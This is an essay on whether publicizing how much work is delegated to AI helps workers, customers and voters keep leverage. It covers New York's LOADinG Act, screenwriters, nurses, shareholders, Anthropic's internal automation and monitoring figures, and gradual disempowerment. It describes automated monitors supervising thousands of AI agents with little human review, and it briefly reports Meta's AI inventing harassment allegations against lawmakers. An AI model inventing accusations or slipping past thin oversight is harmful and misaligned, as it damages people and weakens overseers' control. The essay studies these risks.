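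In June 2023, New York state senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced a bill to make state agencies reveal how they use software to make decisions. The Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government (LOADinG) Act contained nothing about jobs for its first year. Gonzalez added job protections on June 3, 2024, three days before both houses passed the bill, according to *New York's LOADinG Act*, a critical history from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank.

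The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2023), would have made agencies disclose a great deal. Before using software to help decide who gets housing assistance, for example, an agency would have had to test it for accuracy and bias, send the results to the governor and legislative leaders, and post them online. It would also have had to give trained staff the power to overrule the software. Agencies would have had to tell the legislature what human decision-making their existing systems supported or replaced, which is close to a full account of what they had delegated to AI.

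The job protections stopped agencies from using such software in any way that made employees lose jobs, hours or wages. Agencies also couldn't give software duties that employees already performed or would ordinarily perform in the future.

New York governors often sign a bill after legislative leaders agree to amend it. Governor Hochul did this twice with the LOADinG Act, and the two halves of the law fared very differently.

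| Date | Disclosure and oversight | Job protections |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Human review, published tests, reports to the legislature | State staff, for present and future duties |
| February 2025 | Only a list of software used in decisions about employees, and an inventory of AI that directly affects the public | State staff, for present duties only, until July 2028 |
| December 2025 | Published tests and broad lists return, and now cover local government | Extended to schools and public universities |
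| February 2026 | Legislators repeal what they had just restored; local bodies list employment software "to the extent feasible" | Extended to counties, cities, towns and villages |

The strictest disclosure rules never took effect, and even supporters had trouble following the changes. New York State United Teachers (2025), the state's main teachers' union, told legislators in a memo backing the expansion that the February 2025 amendment required human review of AI decisions. The amendment's text, published by the New York State Assembly, shows that requirement among the passages legislators deleted.

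Critics think the unions only wanted the job protections. The Empire Center, a think tank that favors smaller government, calls the unions' concerns about ethics and accuracy a pretext. It quotes an officer of the Public Employees Federation telling lawmakers, "We need to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI systems." It points out that the state's clerical workforce fell by about two-thirds between 1988 and 2023 as technology improved, and regards this as progress. The Manhattan Institute argues that the act now prevents AI from doing almost any task that civil servants do, and that this will make public services slower and more expensive.

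This probably overstates the law's reach. Since the 2026 amendment, the job protections have applied only to AI that could affect the public's safety, welfare or rights. An agency could argue that the protections don't cover software for transcribing staff meetings.

The unions describe their aims differently. The teachers' union objected that governments were using AI without oversight and without telling the people affected. In a statement on the signing, the president of the New York State AFL-CIO praised both the transparency and the job protections. But CSEA's *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a leaflet from a public employees' union, begins with protection from displacement and then mentions disclosure.

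It's unclear whether the unions gave up disclosure to keep the job protections, because the governor and legislators negotiated the amendments in private. Cost may also have mattered, since a village with five employees would struggle to test software for bias. But the result is consistent with which groups had leverage. New York forbids public employees to strike, so their unions have learned to be effective in politics. People who apply for public benefits would have gained most from the published tests, but they have no comparable organization.

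The disclosure that survived has revealed little. New York published its first AI inventory on December 30, 2025. Zou (2026) found in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* that only 13 of about 100 state agencies reported any tools, 19 in total. The motor vehicles department listed software that translates forms but not the facial recognition it has used since 2010. The official in charge of the inventory told legislators he would guess that the list "is smaller than it should be." California disclosed even less, reporting that none of its agencies used AI in a high-risk way.

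New York's inventory also leaves out "back-office or purely internal" tools, so it could miss software that does clerks' work without dealing with the public. The job protections may discourage agencies from disclosing the tools they use. The protections and the inventory share a definition of AI, so an agency that lists a tool in effect admits that the protections apply to that tool. This would help a union complain that the tool has taken over someone's duties.

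Disclosure did not win the job protections, because they came first. The governor had signed them for state workers a year before the first inventory appeared, and their expansion to schools and universities by December 19, eleven days before it. The unions relied on their political influence and on what their members already knew. DC 37's *Making AI Work for Labor* (2026), from New York City's largest municipal union, asks members to report how their agencies use AI. Their reports may prove more complete than the state's inventory, because members notice when software starts doing their work.

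### What screenwriters won by striking

The Writers Guild of America, the union for American film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Its new contract required a company to tell a writer if any material it gave them contained AI-generated text. LAist reports that the clause was meant to keep studios from undermining writers' pay.

The disclosure clause protects pay because of other rules in the contract. A writer usually earns less for rewriting someone else's screenplay than for writing the first version, so a studio could otherwise have AI produce a rough draft and hire a writer to "rewrite" it for the lower fee. WGA West's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the contract prevents this by treating the writer as the first writer of any AI-generated screenplay. AI text also can't reduce the writer's credit.

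Suppose, with invented figures, that a first screenplay pays $100,000 and a rewrite pays $60,000. A writer who learns that the draft came from AI can claim the extra $40,000. The pay rule entitles her to that money, but without the disclosure clause she might never find out. Disclosure alone would still leave her with $60,000. Similarly, the Indonesian rice cards were useful because households had a right to 15 kilograms.

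The clause gives writers the information when they need it and can use it, and the contract lets the Guild take disputes to an arbitrator. But a studio that conceals its use of AI may not get caught, and it is unclear how often writers have used the clause to claim more money.

In 2026, the Guild and the studios reached a new agreement within weeks and without a strike (Fortune, 2026). It keeps the earlier protections and adds another disclosure requirement. According to the WGA summary, a company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system must notify the Guild in writing, and the Guild can then ask to discuss the license, including any payment to writers. The company must hold that discussion, but the summary mentions no obligation to pay. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary fairly light on AI.

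The Guild also prioritized its health fund, which had been strained by fewer jobs and rising medical costs. The companies agreed to contribute an estimated $280 million more. WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* explains that, in return, the Guild accepted a contract of four years instead of the usual three. The AI terms may be modest because writers cared more about health insurance, or because a shrinking industry left them with less bargaining power. If the studios sign large training licenses before the contract ends in May 2030, the Guild will learn of them from the notices, but it may have to wait until the contract ends to threaten another strike.

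For the screenwriters, then, leverage came first. The strike produced the disclosure clause, and the clause helps writers collect what the strike won.

### Twelve nurses at Montefiore

A dispute at Montefiore Medical Center, a hospital in the Bronx, shows how difficult it can be to enforce protections against AI. In January 2026, nearly 15,000 nurses went on strike at Montefiore and two other New York hospital systems. Kriak's *From the Picket Line to the Bottom Line* reports that the strike lasted 41 days and forced hospitals to postpone operations and pay for expensive temporary staff. The nurses' new three-year contracts included protections against AI.

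Within months, Montefiore laid off all 12 nurses in its utilization review department, whose job was to persuade insurers that patients' treatment was medically necessary. The hospital had introduced software from Datavant. In *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*, Thubron reports that one of the nurses, Marilyn Shuler, said they returned from the strike to find that their work had changed without explanation. The nurses assumed the software would help clear the backlog from the strike, but managers told them to keep using it after the number of cases returned to normal, according to The Real News Network.

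The nurses told their union, the New York State Nurses Association, and the union contacted management. About three months later, the nurses received 45 days' notice. The union says AI replaced them, in violation of the new contract.

Montefiore calls the union's claims "inaccurate and misleading." It told the Bronx Times that the software is a "nonclinical program" that helps with paperwork (*Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI*). Datavant describes itself on its website as an AI platform. None of these reports mentions a ruling by an arbitrator or court, so whether Montefiore broke the contract remains unsettled.

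New York's layoff checkbox would not have helped the nurses, because 12 layoffs are too few to require a WARN notice. They discovered the software by working with it, but that knowledge did not save their jobs. They might have done better if the hospital had told the union about its plans during the strike, when the union could have refused to settle without a specific promise about their department.

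These 12 nurses also had less leverage than the 15,000. A hospital can't treat patients without bedside nurses, but it could apparently handle insurance claims without people in utilization review. The 12 depended on other nurses being willing to strike for them, and most American union contracts rule out strikes until they expire. Without a strike, they had to rely on the wording of the contract and on public sympathy. The union held an online town hall with a city council member, but public sympathy puts little financial pressure on a hospital if patients keep coming.

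### Investors can demand a report

Unions also have some influence as investors, because their members' pension funds own shares. For 2024, the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, filed proposals asking several technology and media companies to publish a report on how they use AI, how the board oversees it, and what ethical guidelines they follow. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, refused requests from Apple and Disney to leave the proposals off their ballots.

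The proposal won 37.5 percent of the vote at Apple in February 2024 and 43.3 percent at Netflix that June. It failed at both companies, whose boards opposed it, but this was unusually strong support for a new subject. Such votes are normally advisory, so even a majority would not have bound the companies, but directors still have reason to notice when more than a third of the vote goes against them.

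In June 2024, Apple published principles for responsible AI, with commitments on privacy and on avoiding stereotypes. Apple released them alongside its new AI products, so it might have published them without the vote. The principles cover what Apple's AI does for users and don't describe which tasks AI has taken over from Apple's employees.

Shareholder votes may be a poorer guide to investors' opinions from now on. In November 2025, SEC staff stopped ruling on most company requests to exclude proposals for the 2026 season, which made it easier for companies to leave proposals out and avoid embarrassing results.

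In these campaigns, investors used their votes to press for disclosure. It's less clear that they would use the resulting reports to protect workers. Some shareholders probably supported the proposals because they feared lawsuits over copyright or discrimination, and they might welcome news that a company had automated a third of its customer service. A pension fund for teachers or electricians has more reason to object, but its managers usually have a legal duty to put its members' financial interests first.

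### Do customers leave, or only complain?

Customers often say they dislike AI, but their purchases don't always reflect that. In The Conversation in 2025, the economist Martin Abel described an experiment in which about 650 people read the first half of a short story written by ChatGPT. The researchers told half of the readers that AI was the author and the rest that a human novelist was. Readers who thought AI had written the story found it more predictable and less authentic. But when the researchers offered to show them the ending in exchange for part of their payment or some tedious work, both groups gave up about the same amount. Nearly 40 percent of those who thought a human had written the story said they would have paid less if AI had written it.

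Research on trust suggests that people do dislike AI use. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report thirteen experiments in which people placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI in their work than in those who did not. But a client may trust a designer less and still hire her because her rates are low.

An older experiment, *Machines vs. Humans* (2019) by Xueming Luo and colleagues, measured actual sales. A financial company made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, using people for some calls and a chatbot for others. The chatbot sold about as much as skilled staff when customers didn't know what it was. When it disclosed at the start of the call that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80 percent. Customers became curt and thought the chatbot knew less, although it followed the same script.

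Both results can be right. A reader who has started a story wants to know how it ends, whoever wrote it, while someone who gets an unexpected sales call is looking for a reason to hang up. The calls also took place before ChatGPT existed, and customers with more AI experience reacted less strongly, so the loss would probably be smaller today.

Disclosure to customers can therefore reduce sales on its own. In the experiment, it reached every customer just before a decision, whereas almost no customers see a form in a state database. But the lost sales also give companies a reason to hide the AI. Luo and colleagues found that the company lost fewer sales when it disclosed the chatbot later, and a company free to choose would presumably wait until the customer had paid.

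The experiments also don't show that customers will defend workers. The people who hung up on the chatbot were worried about getting poor service. If the chatbot improves, that worry should fade, even if the company has dismissed its entire sales staff. A boycott on the workers' behalf would need customers who care what happened to the workers, and we can learn little from these experiments about how many do.

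### What voters got from the governor

Voters in New York influenced AI policy in 2026 with little help from a disclosure law. Governor Hochul imposed a temporary moratorium on large data centers, including those that run AI, without waiting for the legislature. She made it a key part of her re-election campaign when polls showed that voters were deeply skeptical of data centers, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*.

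This is reasonable evidence that voters have leverage, since candidates rarely campaign on policies they expect to lose them votes, but it doesn't prove that the candidate acted because of the polls. Information probably played some part, because people have to hear about a planned data center before they can oppose it. But a building the size of several football fields is hard to keep secret, and residents can object to its noise or electricity use without knowing anything about the software inside.

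Hochul vetoed a disclosure bill, however, that the legislature had passed almost unanimously. It would have required generative AI services to warn users that the services' answers may be inaccurate. Two legislators, Gonzalez and Clyde Vanel, introduced the bill after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including both of them. Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other technology companies had lobbied against it, as had Netflix and the Motion Picture Association.

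She said the bill was too broad because it would have required warnings even on fiction and art that nobody expects to be factual. She also said it might violate constitutional protections for speech. The companies had also raised constitutional objections. Their lobbying came before the veto and may have persuaded her, but she may have reached the same view independently.

The contrast with the moratorium still suggests that votes are most useful when many voters care strongly about an issue. Many had strong opinions about data centers, and the companies' opposition did not stop her from acting. Most voters cared less about the warning than the companies did, and few were likely to change their vote over a line of small print that ChatGPT already displays, so she could veto the bill with little political risk.

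If employers had to publish how much work they hand to AI, voters might treat the requirement as paperwork, as they seem to have treated the accuracy warning. Or they might care about it as much as they care about data centers, if enough of them expected to lose their own jobs. Even on data centers, voters have had only limited success. The legislature also passed a stricter moratorium, which technology companies strongly oppose, but Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed it when she rejected the warnings.

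## Would publicizing AI delegation still help once human labor and custom count for little?

Governor Hochul had an election to win, and New York's unions had members the state still needed. Disclosure would be less likely to help if AI did most of the work and people had little to spend. Companies would then have no reason to fear a strike and little reason to fear losing people's custom, meaning their purchases. No such economy exists yet, so any answer rests mostly on argument. But some AI companies have begun to publish how much of their own work they delegate to AI, and their figures give some idea of who could check such disclosures and who could act on them.

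### What AI companies already publish

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its software, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

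In September 2026, Anthropic published a wider set of figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They include an index based on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement in a task) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at that level for 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It did not reach AL5 in any of the work Anthropic measured.

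Anthropic has also delegated most of the supervision. In August, about 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) were working at any one time on its busiest internal platform. An automated monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked roughly 21,000, or one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of those records.

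Outsiders can't check most of these numbers. Anthropic built its index from internal records, including staff messages. For some of its earlier figures, Claude judged whether Claude had completed a task successfully. Staff surveys have problems too. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its researchers how much more they produced with its newest model than without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, points out that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also doubts the estimate, and calls better measurement "hard but doable."

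*Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that companies and independent organizations track other figures, such as how researchers spend their time and the share of a laboratory's research budget spent on capital instead of staff. Budgets are probably harder to misjudge than one's own productivity.

Between August and October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has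 to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that withholding details makes the report harder to check, but argued that publishing them would have given competitors a roadmap for going faster. Publicizing delegation carries a similar risk more generally, because a company that learns how much work a rival has handed to AI may hurry to do the same. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company and monitor its figures, which would make the figures more trustworthy without publishing every detail.

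It is less clear who would act on an alarming figure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation in September, but President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected the idea of new rules, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Households have little custom to withhold, since 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German investment site. Anthropic has also had public shareholders since its shares began trading in November 2026, but many of them probably see a rising index as good news.

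Its researchers have more leverage because Claude can't yet do their jobs without them. In September, one of them, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives," which drew much attention. But the index partly measures how much the company needs people like him. If it rises from 26 percent to 90 percent, a threat by researchers to resign will probably matter much less.

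### Does information change anything without bargaining power?

The simplest objection to publicizing delegation is that people with no labor or custom worth withholding can't act on the information. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz raises it in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, noting that Kulveit and colleagues propose a lot of measuring and asking, "if you find an issue then what do you do about it?" He also doubts that social norms against handing too much to AI would hold unless people could identify and punish those who broke them.

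Much of the evidence supports him. Layoff notices rarely saved jobs, and publicity about dangerous workplaces made little measurable difference where unions were weak.

Information could still make some difference. New York's heart surgeons appear to have improved with little commercial pressure, because they already wanted their patients to live. Some owners of AI companies may similarly want people to stay in charge, and could slow down if they discovered how much they had delegated. Anthropic published its index without a law requiring it, although it may have hoped to influence future regulation or reassure its customers.

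Information can also help people plan, even if no organization changes its behavior. A student who learns that companies have automated most junior programming jobs could train as an electrician. A couple could pay off their mortgage before one of them loses a job. These benefits would shrink as AI took over more occupations, because the student would have fewer safe jobs to train for.

The objection is therefore strongest when an organization and everyone with power over it profit from delegation. It has little bearing on the years before that happens.

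### A warning with a time limit

Publicity about AI delegation could be a valuable warning if it reached people while they still had leverage. They may need it because ordinary economic news could stay good until late in the process. Kulveit and colleagues think rapid growth might hide a loss of influence. In a simplified model they present, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete, so workers who judged their position by their pay would be most confident shortly before the collapse.

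The same paper proposes measuring human influence directly. For the economy, it suggests tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labor and capital, along with how much AI systems spend without supervision and what fraction of major corporate decisions they mostly make. For culture, it suggests tracking how much popular content people still create and how common and deep relationships between people and AI become. Its proposed political measures include AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, whether voting still affects what governments do, and the complexity of new laws, as a rough guide to whether citizens can understand them.

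They would also look for ways that losing influence in one area leads to losing it in another. For example, a company might use its profits from automation to lobby against taxes on automation, with AI systems writing much of the lobbying material.

Most of these measures would be hard to calculate. If software recommends closing a factory and the chief executive approves the plan after reading a one-page summary, it isn't obvious who made the decision. Calculating AI's share of GDP would require a rule for dividing a company's income between its software and the people who use it. Anthropic's index avoids some of these problems by rating individual tasks, but it covers one unusually well-documented company.

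An alarm also needs a threshold, and no one knows where to set it. Kulveit and colleagues list as a research question the tipping points beyond which people could no longer recover their influence. Mowshowitz thinks humanity could pass such a point, possibly within a few years, well before suffering the worst consequences. Until researchers can estimate the threshold, a reader who sees an index rise from 26 to 40 percent can tell that delegation is increasing but not how much time is left.

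The earlier model of customer pressure shows how much time a group might gain from better information. In that example, disclosure deters the company only while its expected loss is above $2 million a year. Suppose customers who object to the practice account for 80 percent of sales at first, and their share falls by 10 percentage points a year as they lose income.

| Years from the start | Group's share of sales | Expected loss if half the group notices | Expected loss if everyone notices |
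|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | $3.2 million | $6.4 million |
| 3 | 50% | $2.0 million | $4.0 million |
| 5.5 | 25% | $1.0 million | $2.0 million |
| 8 | 0% | $0 | $0 |

Disclosure deters the company for 3 years if half the group notices and for 5.5 years if everyone does. Publicity could therefore add at most 2.5 years, unless it also made people more willing to leave.

The time gained is 25 percentage points divided by the yearly fall in the group's share. If the share fell by 20 points a year, perfect information would add only 15 months. Delays in disclosure also matter. If legislators took two years to pass a disclosure law and companies took another year to publish their first reports, the reports would arrive in year 3, just when the deterrent would stop working if only half the group were paying attention.

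A real decline would not be this steady, and the company would have other customers. But even if the decline were smoother or slower, the company could still resume the practice once the group's share fell far enough. The extra years would have a lasting benefit only if people used them to obtain something that did not depend on their spending.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) reaches a similar result by simulating a government. In the simulation, people's ability to govern falls beyond recovery in 15 to 20 years. This takes 25 to 35 years if people can formally challenge AI decisions and governments reserve some attention for important but less visible problems. Sahoo chose the equations behind these numbers, so they are poor evidence about how long people really have. The paper's explanation of why the measures only delay the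 loss is more useful. Someone has to maintain the procedures, audit the AI systems and bring the challenges, and governments that rely on AI may stop training or employing people who can.

### Could votes and courts outlast the need for workers?

A vote doesn't depend on the voter's income, and a court is supposed to hear a case even if no one wants to employ the plaintiff. This formal power might protect people long after their labor had lost its value. Voters could then use disclosures to decide what to demand, and plaintiffs could use them to identify whom to sue.

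The political influence of retired people offers some support for this view. Most no longer work, and many pay little income tax, but elected politicians are often afraid to cut their pensions. If governments listened only to people they needed for production, pensioners would have much less influence than they do.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments heed citizens partly because governments need them. They cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European states became more responsive as they came to depend on their people for taxes and soldiers. Governments had a reason to build schools when they needed educated workers, and to extend political rights when they needed a motivated army. Even tax collection works mainly because most people pay without anyone forcing them.

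This history explains why rulers granted rights better than it explains why they continue to honor them. Once people can vote, politicians who want to take the vote away first have to win elections or defy them. But an election result matters only if officials and police carry it out. A president who loses an election and refuses to leave will find it hard to stay if the people who run the ministries stop obeying. If AI systems ran the ministries instead, whether the president could stay would depend largely on whose orders those systems followed.

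Mowshowitz doubts that taxes are as important to representation as Kulveit and colleagues suggest. He mentions Mitt Romney's complaint during the 2012 presidential campaign that 47 percent of Americans paid no income tax. Those Americans kept the right to vote, and the remark embarrassed Romney. But many of them paid other taxes and many had jobs, so their case doesn't show what would happen to people the economy did not need at all.

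Despite his doubt about taxes, Mowshowitz isn't optimistic about votes. He thinks ordinary people already have little real influence, and that what they have depends on what they could do if the government ignored them. They can vote, strike or rebel, and those in charge know that they need workers. He expects AI to remove that need and make rebellion much harder. On this account, whether people pay taxes hardly matters once they are no longer needed.

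The examples of retired people and Norway don't show whether publicizing AI delegation would still help once human labor and custom count for little. Retired people live among workers who have retired parents and expect to retire themselves, and Norway has oil income but still needs most of its people to work.

Even so, formal power would probably last longer than labor's bargaining power. An employer can replace a department in a few months, but a government that wants to weaken elections usually has to change laws, win over judges and overcome opposition. Disclosure to voters and courts may therefore stay useful longest. How much longer is unknown, and formal power could also erode in less visible ways. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if AI systems write and interpret more of the law, it may become too complex for people to use without their own AI system.

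### Would it help if everyone had an AI assistant?

Disclosure often fails because hardly anyone reads it, and an AI assistant could overcome this by reading it for people. Suppose a bank publishes a notice that software now decides who gets a loan. A rejected applicant might never see it, but her assistant could read it, find thousands of other people with similar complaints and propose a joint case against the bank. An assistant could also compare what a company told the state about a layoff with what it told investors. More people would notice what was disclosed, and they could act together much more easily.

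Kulveit and colleagues recommend AI delegates of this kind, among other measures. But Jan Kulveit argues in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that these delegates would not be enough, even if each served its owner faithfully.

Companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and could afford better ones. A person who sues a large company today already faces a stronger legal team, but that team is human, and a talented lawyer can sometimes outsmart it. Kulveit expects an inexpensive personal assistant to lose against a corporate system with a far larger computing budget.

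Companies may also gain more from AI than individuals do. A large company now has to divide mental work among thousands of employees, who misunderstand each other and lose information. The company's AI systems could avoid much of this by sharing information and pursuing one strategy, while those working for individuals would have to reconcile their owners' conflicting aims.

Readers who replied to Kulveit disputed some of this. One argued that assistants whose owners share values could coordinate far better than human negotiators, so companies would not have all the advantage. Another proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful assistant and have them debate under fixed rules, like a parliament as large as the population. That might reduce inequality between rich and poor, but it would require a government that already wanted to share power.

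Kulveit is unsure how much a difference in intelligence would affect what each side could get. His research group tried to study bargaining between AI systems of unequal ability, but had to cut almost all of the work for lack of money. Good experiments could therefore change the assessment of AI assistants more than further argument would.

A very capable AI assistant might win people as much as the ceiling in Mohseni's bargaining model allows, but it could not raise that ceiling while companies could manage almost as well without people's labor and custom.

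Companies can also refuse to deal with assistants. United Airlines, eBay and others have already moved to block AI agents, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. People might need a legal right to use an assistant before it could compare prices or switch suppliers for them.

Kulveit still thinks AI assistants would be worth having, since people would be worse off if only companies and governments had them. But his preferred solution is something like a state that aims to empower its citizens, which makes assistants a useful addition to formal power but a poor substitute for it.

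### Turning facts into consequences

People who expect to lose leverage could use what they have now to get rules that would still work later. Under such a rule, a disclosed fact would trigger a fixed consequence or give people a power they could use without threatening to strike or shop elsewhere. The tax that Michelle Hinchey dropped from her New York bill would have worked this way.

| Design | What someone has to measure | How a later government could undo it |
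|---|---|---|
| Automatic tax or payment | Labor's share of income, or how much AI each company uses | Change the formula or stop funding the payment |
| Right to sue | Whether AI replaced a worker or made a decision, and the harm that followed | Repeal the right, limit damages or allow compulsory arbitration |
| Veto | Which work or decisions a company plans to hand to AI | Exempt industries or narrow the list of decisions |
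| Ownership stake | How many shares people hold and what votes come with them | Tax the shares heavily, seize them or allow companies to dilute them |

Since 1970, American law has provided extra weeks of unemployment benefits automatically when a state's unemployment rate passes a set level. A similar law for AI might tax corporate profits at 1 percent for every percentage point by which labor's share of income fell below 50 percent, and divide the money among households. If labor's share fell to 46 percent, companies would pay 4 percent of their profits without anyone having to strike or organize a boycott.

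The tax would already apply if the law used labor's share of gross domestic income, which was just below half in the third quarter of 2026, but not if it used the official figure for nonfarm business. If the trigger depended on how much AI each company reported using, companies would have a strong reason to report less. Almost none admitted to using AI on New York's checkbox, even with no tax attached.

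Mowshowitz supports taxing AI income once automation has gone far enough, but he expects it to be difficult. If AI directs most people's work, a company could present almost any income as the product of human labor. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend such taxes, partly to subsidize human participation in important fields. But they warn that the more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to evade it, and that countries with strict rules may fall behind others. They therefore regard taxes and limits on AI mainly as stopgaps.

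Governments can weaken an automatic payment without abolishing it. Congress made the extra unemployment benefits harder to trigger in 1981. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and the state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 2016, the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's highest court upheld the cut. The dividend has survived, perhaps because everyone who receives it has a reason to defend it.

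A right to sue would depend less on what companies chose to report, because courts can order them to hand over internal records. Connecticut's law on automated decisions doesn't give workers this right, since only the attorney general can enforce it. Suppose a law entitled each laid-off worker to $10,000 if the employer had concealed AI's role in the layoff. A case involving 500 workers would be worth $5 million, enough to interest a lawyer. But an employer that admitted using AI would owe nothing, so the law would enforce honest disclosure without protecting jobs. A right to compensation for the automation itself would give workers a claim against honest employers too.

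A veto comes closest to replacing the leverage of labor. If the law forbids a company to use AI for certain work until its workers agree, their refusal hurts the company again. German works councils already have a power like this over software that monitors staff. Veto holders would need to learn of a company's plans before it acted, but the nurses at Montefiore did not learn in advance.

Who held the veto would also matter. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but Mowshowitz asks how a supervisor would help if they didn't understand the decisions and risked being replaced for slowing them down. An elected council with its own experts would be harder to ignore than a single employee. Because a veto can stop a profitable change, it would also give companies the strongest reason to move the work abroad.

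Ownership would give people income and votes without requiring them to work, but the ownership stakes would have to be very large. Rike and Buchanan report that Anthropic's public offering valued the company at $1.4 trillion. A fund that bought 1 percent at that price would spend $14 billion, or roughly $41 for each of about 340 million Americans. Even a 10 percent stake would be worth about $410 per person, and it might be too small to outvote the other owners.

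Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital is not enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. English landowners began the Industrial Revolution rich and powerful but lost influence to entrepreneurs who owned newer kinds of business. A public fund would have to keep buying into new companies, and might need legal protection against the kind of dilution Russian shareholders suffered.

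Legislators could make any of these rules harder to repeal. Sahoo proposes putting budgets for long-term institutions into the constitution, so that only a supermajority could change them. With a two-thirds requirement, 34 of 100 legislators could block a repeal. But the same protection would preserve mistakes, such as a badly chosen measure of labor's share, and Sahoo warns against locking the values of 2026 into systems that later generations can't correct. Constitutional protection would also fail if a government could ignore the courts without losing the cooperation of its officials or police.

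Taxes with triggers have a political advantage while labor still matters, because most companies would pay nothing at first. A company that publicly predicts AI will create as many jobs as it destroys would find it awkward to oppose a tax that applies only if that prediction is wrong. Companies that expected to pay would presumably oppose it anyway, and they would have more money for lobbying each year that legislators waited.
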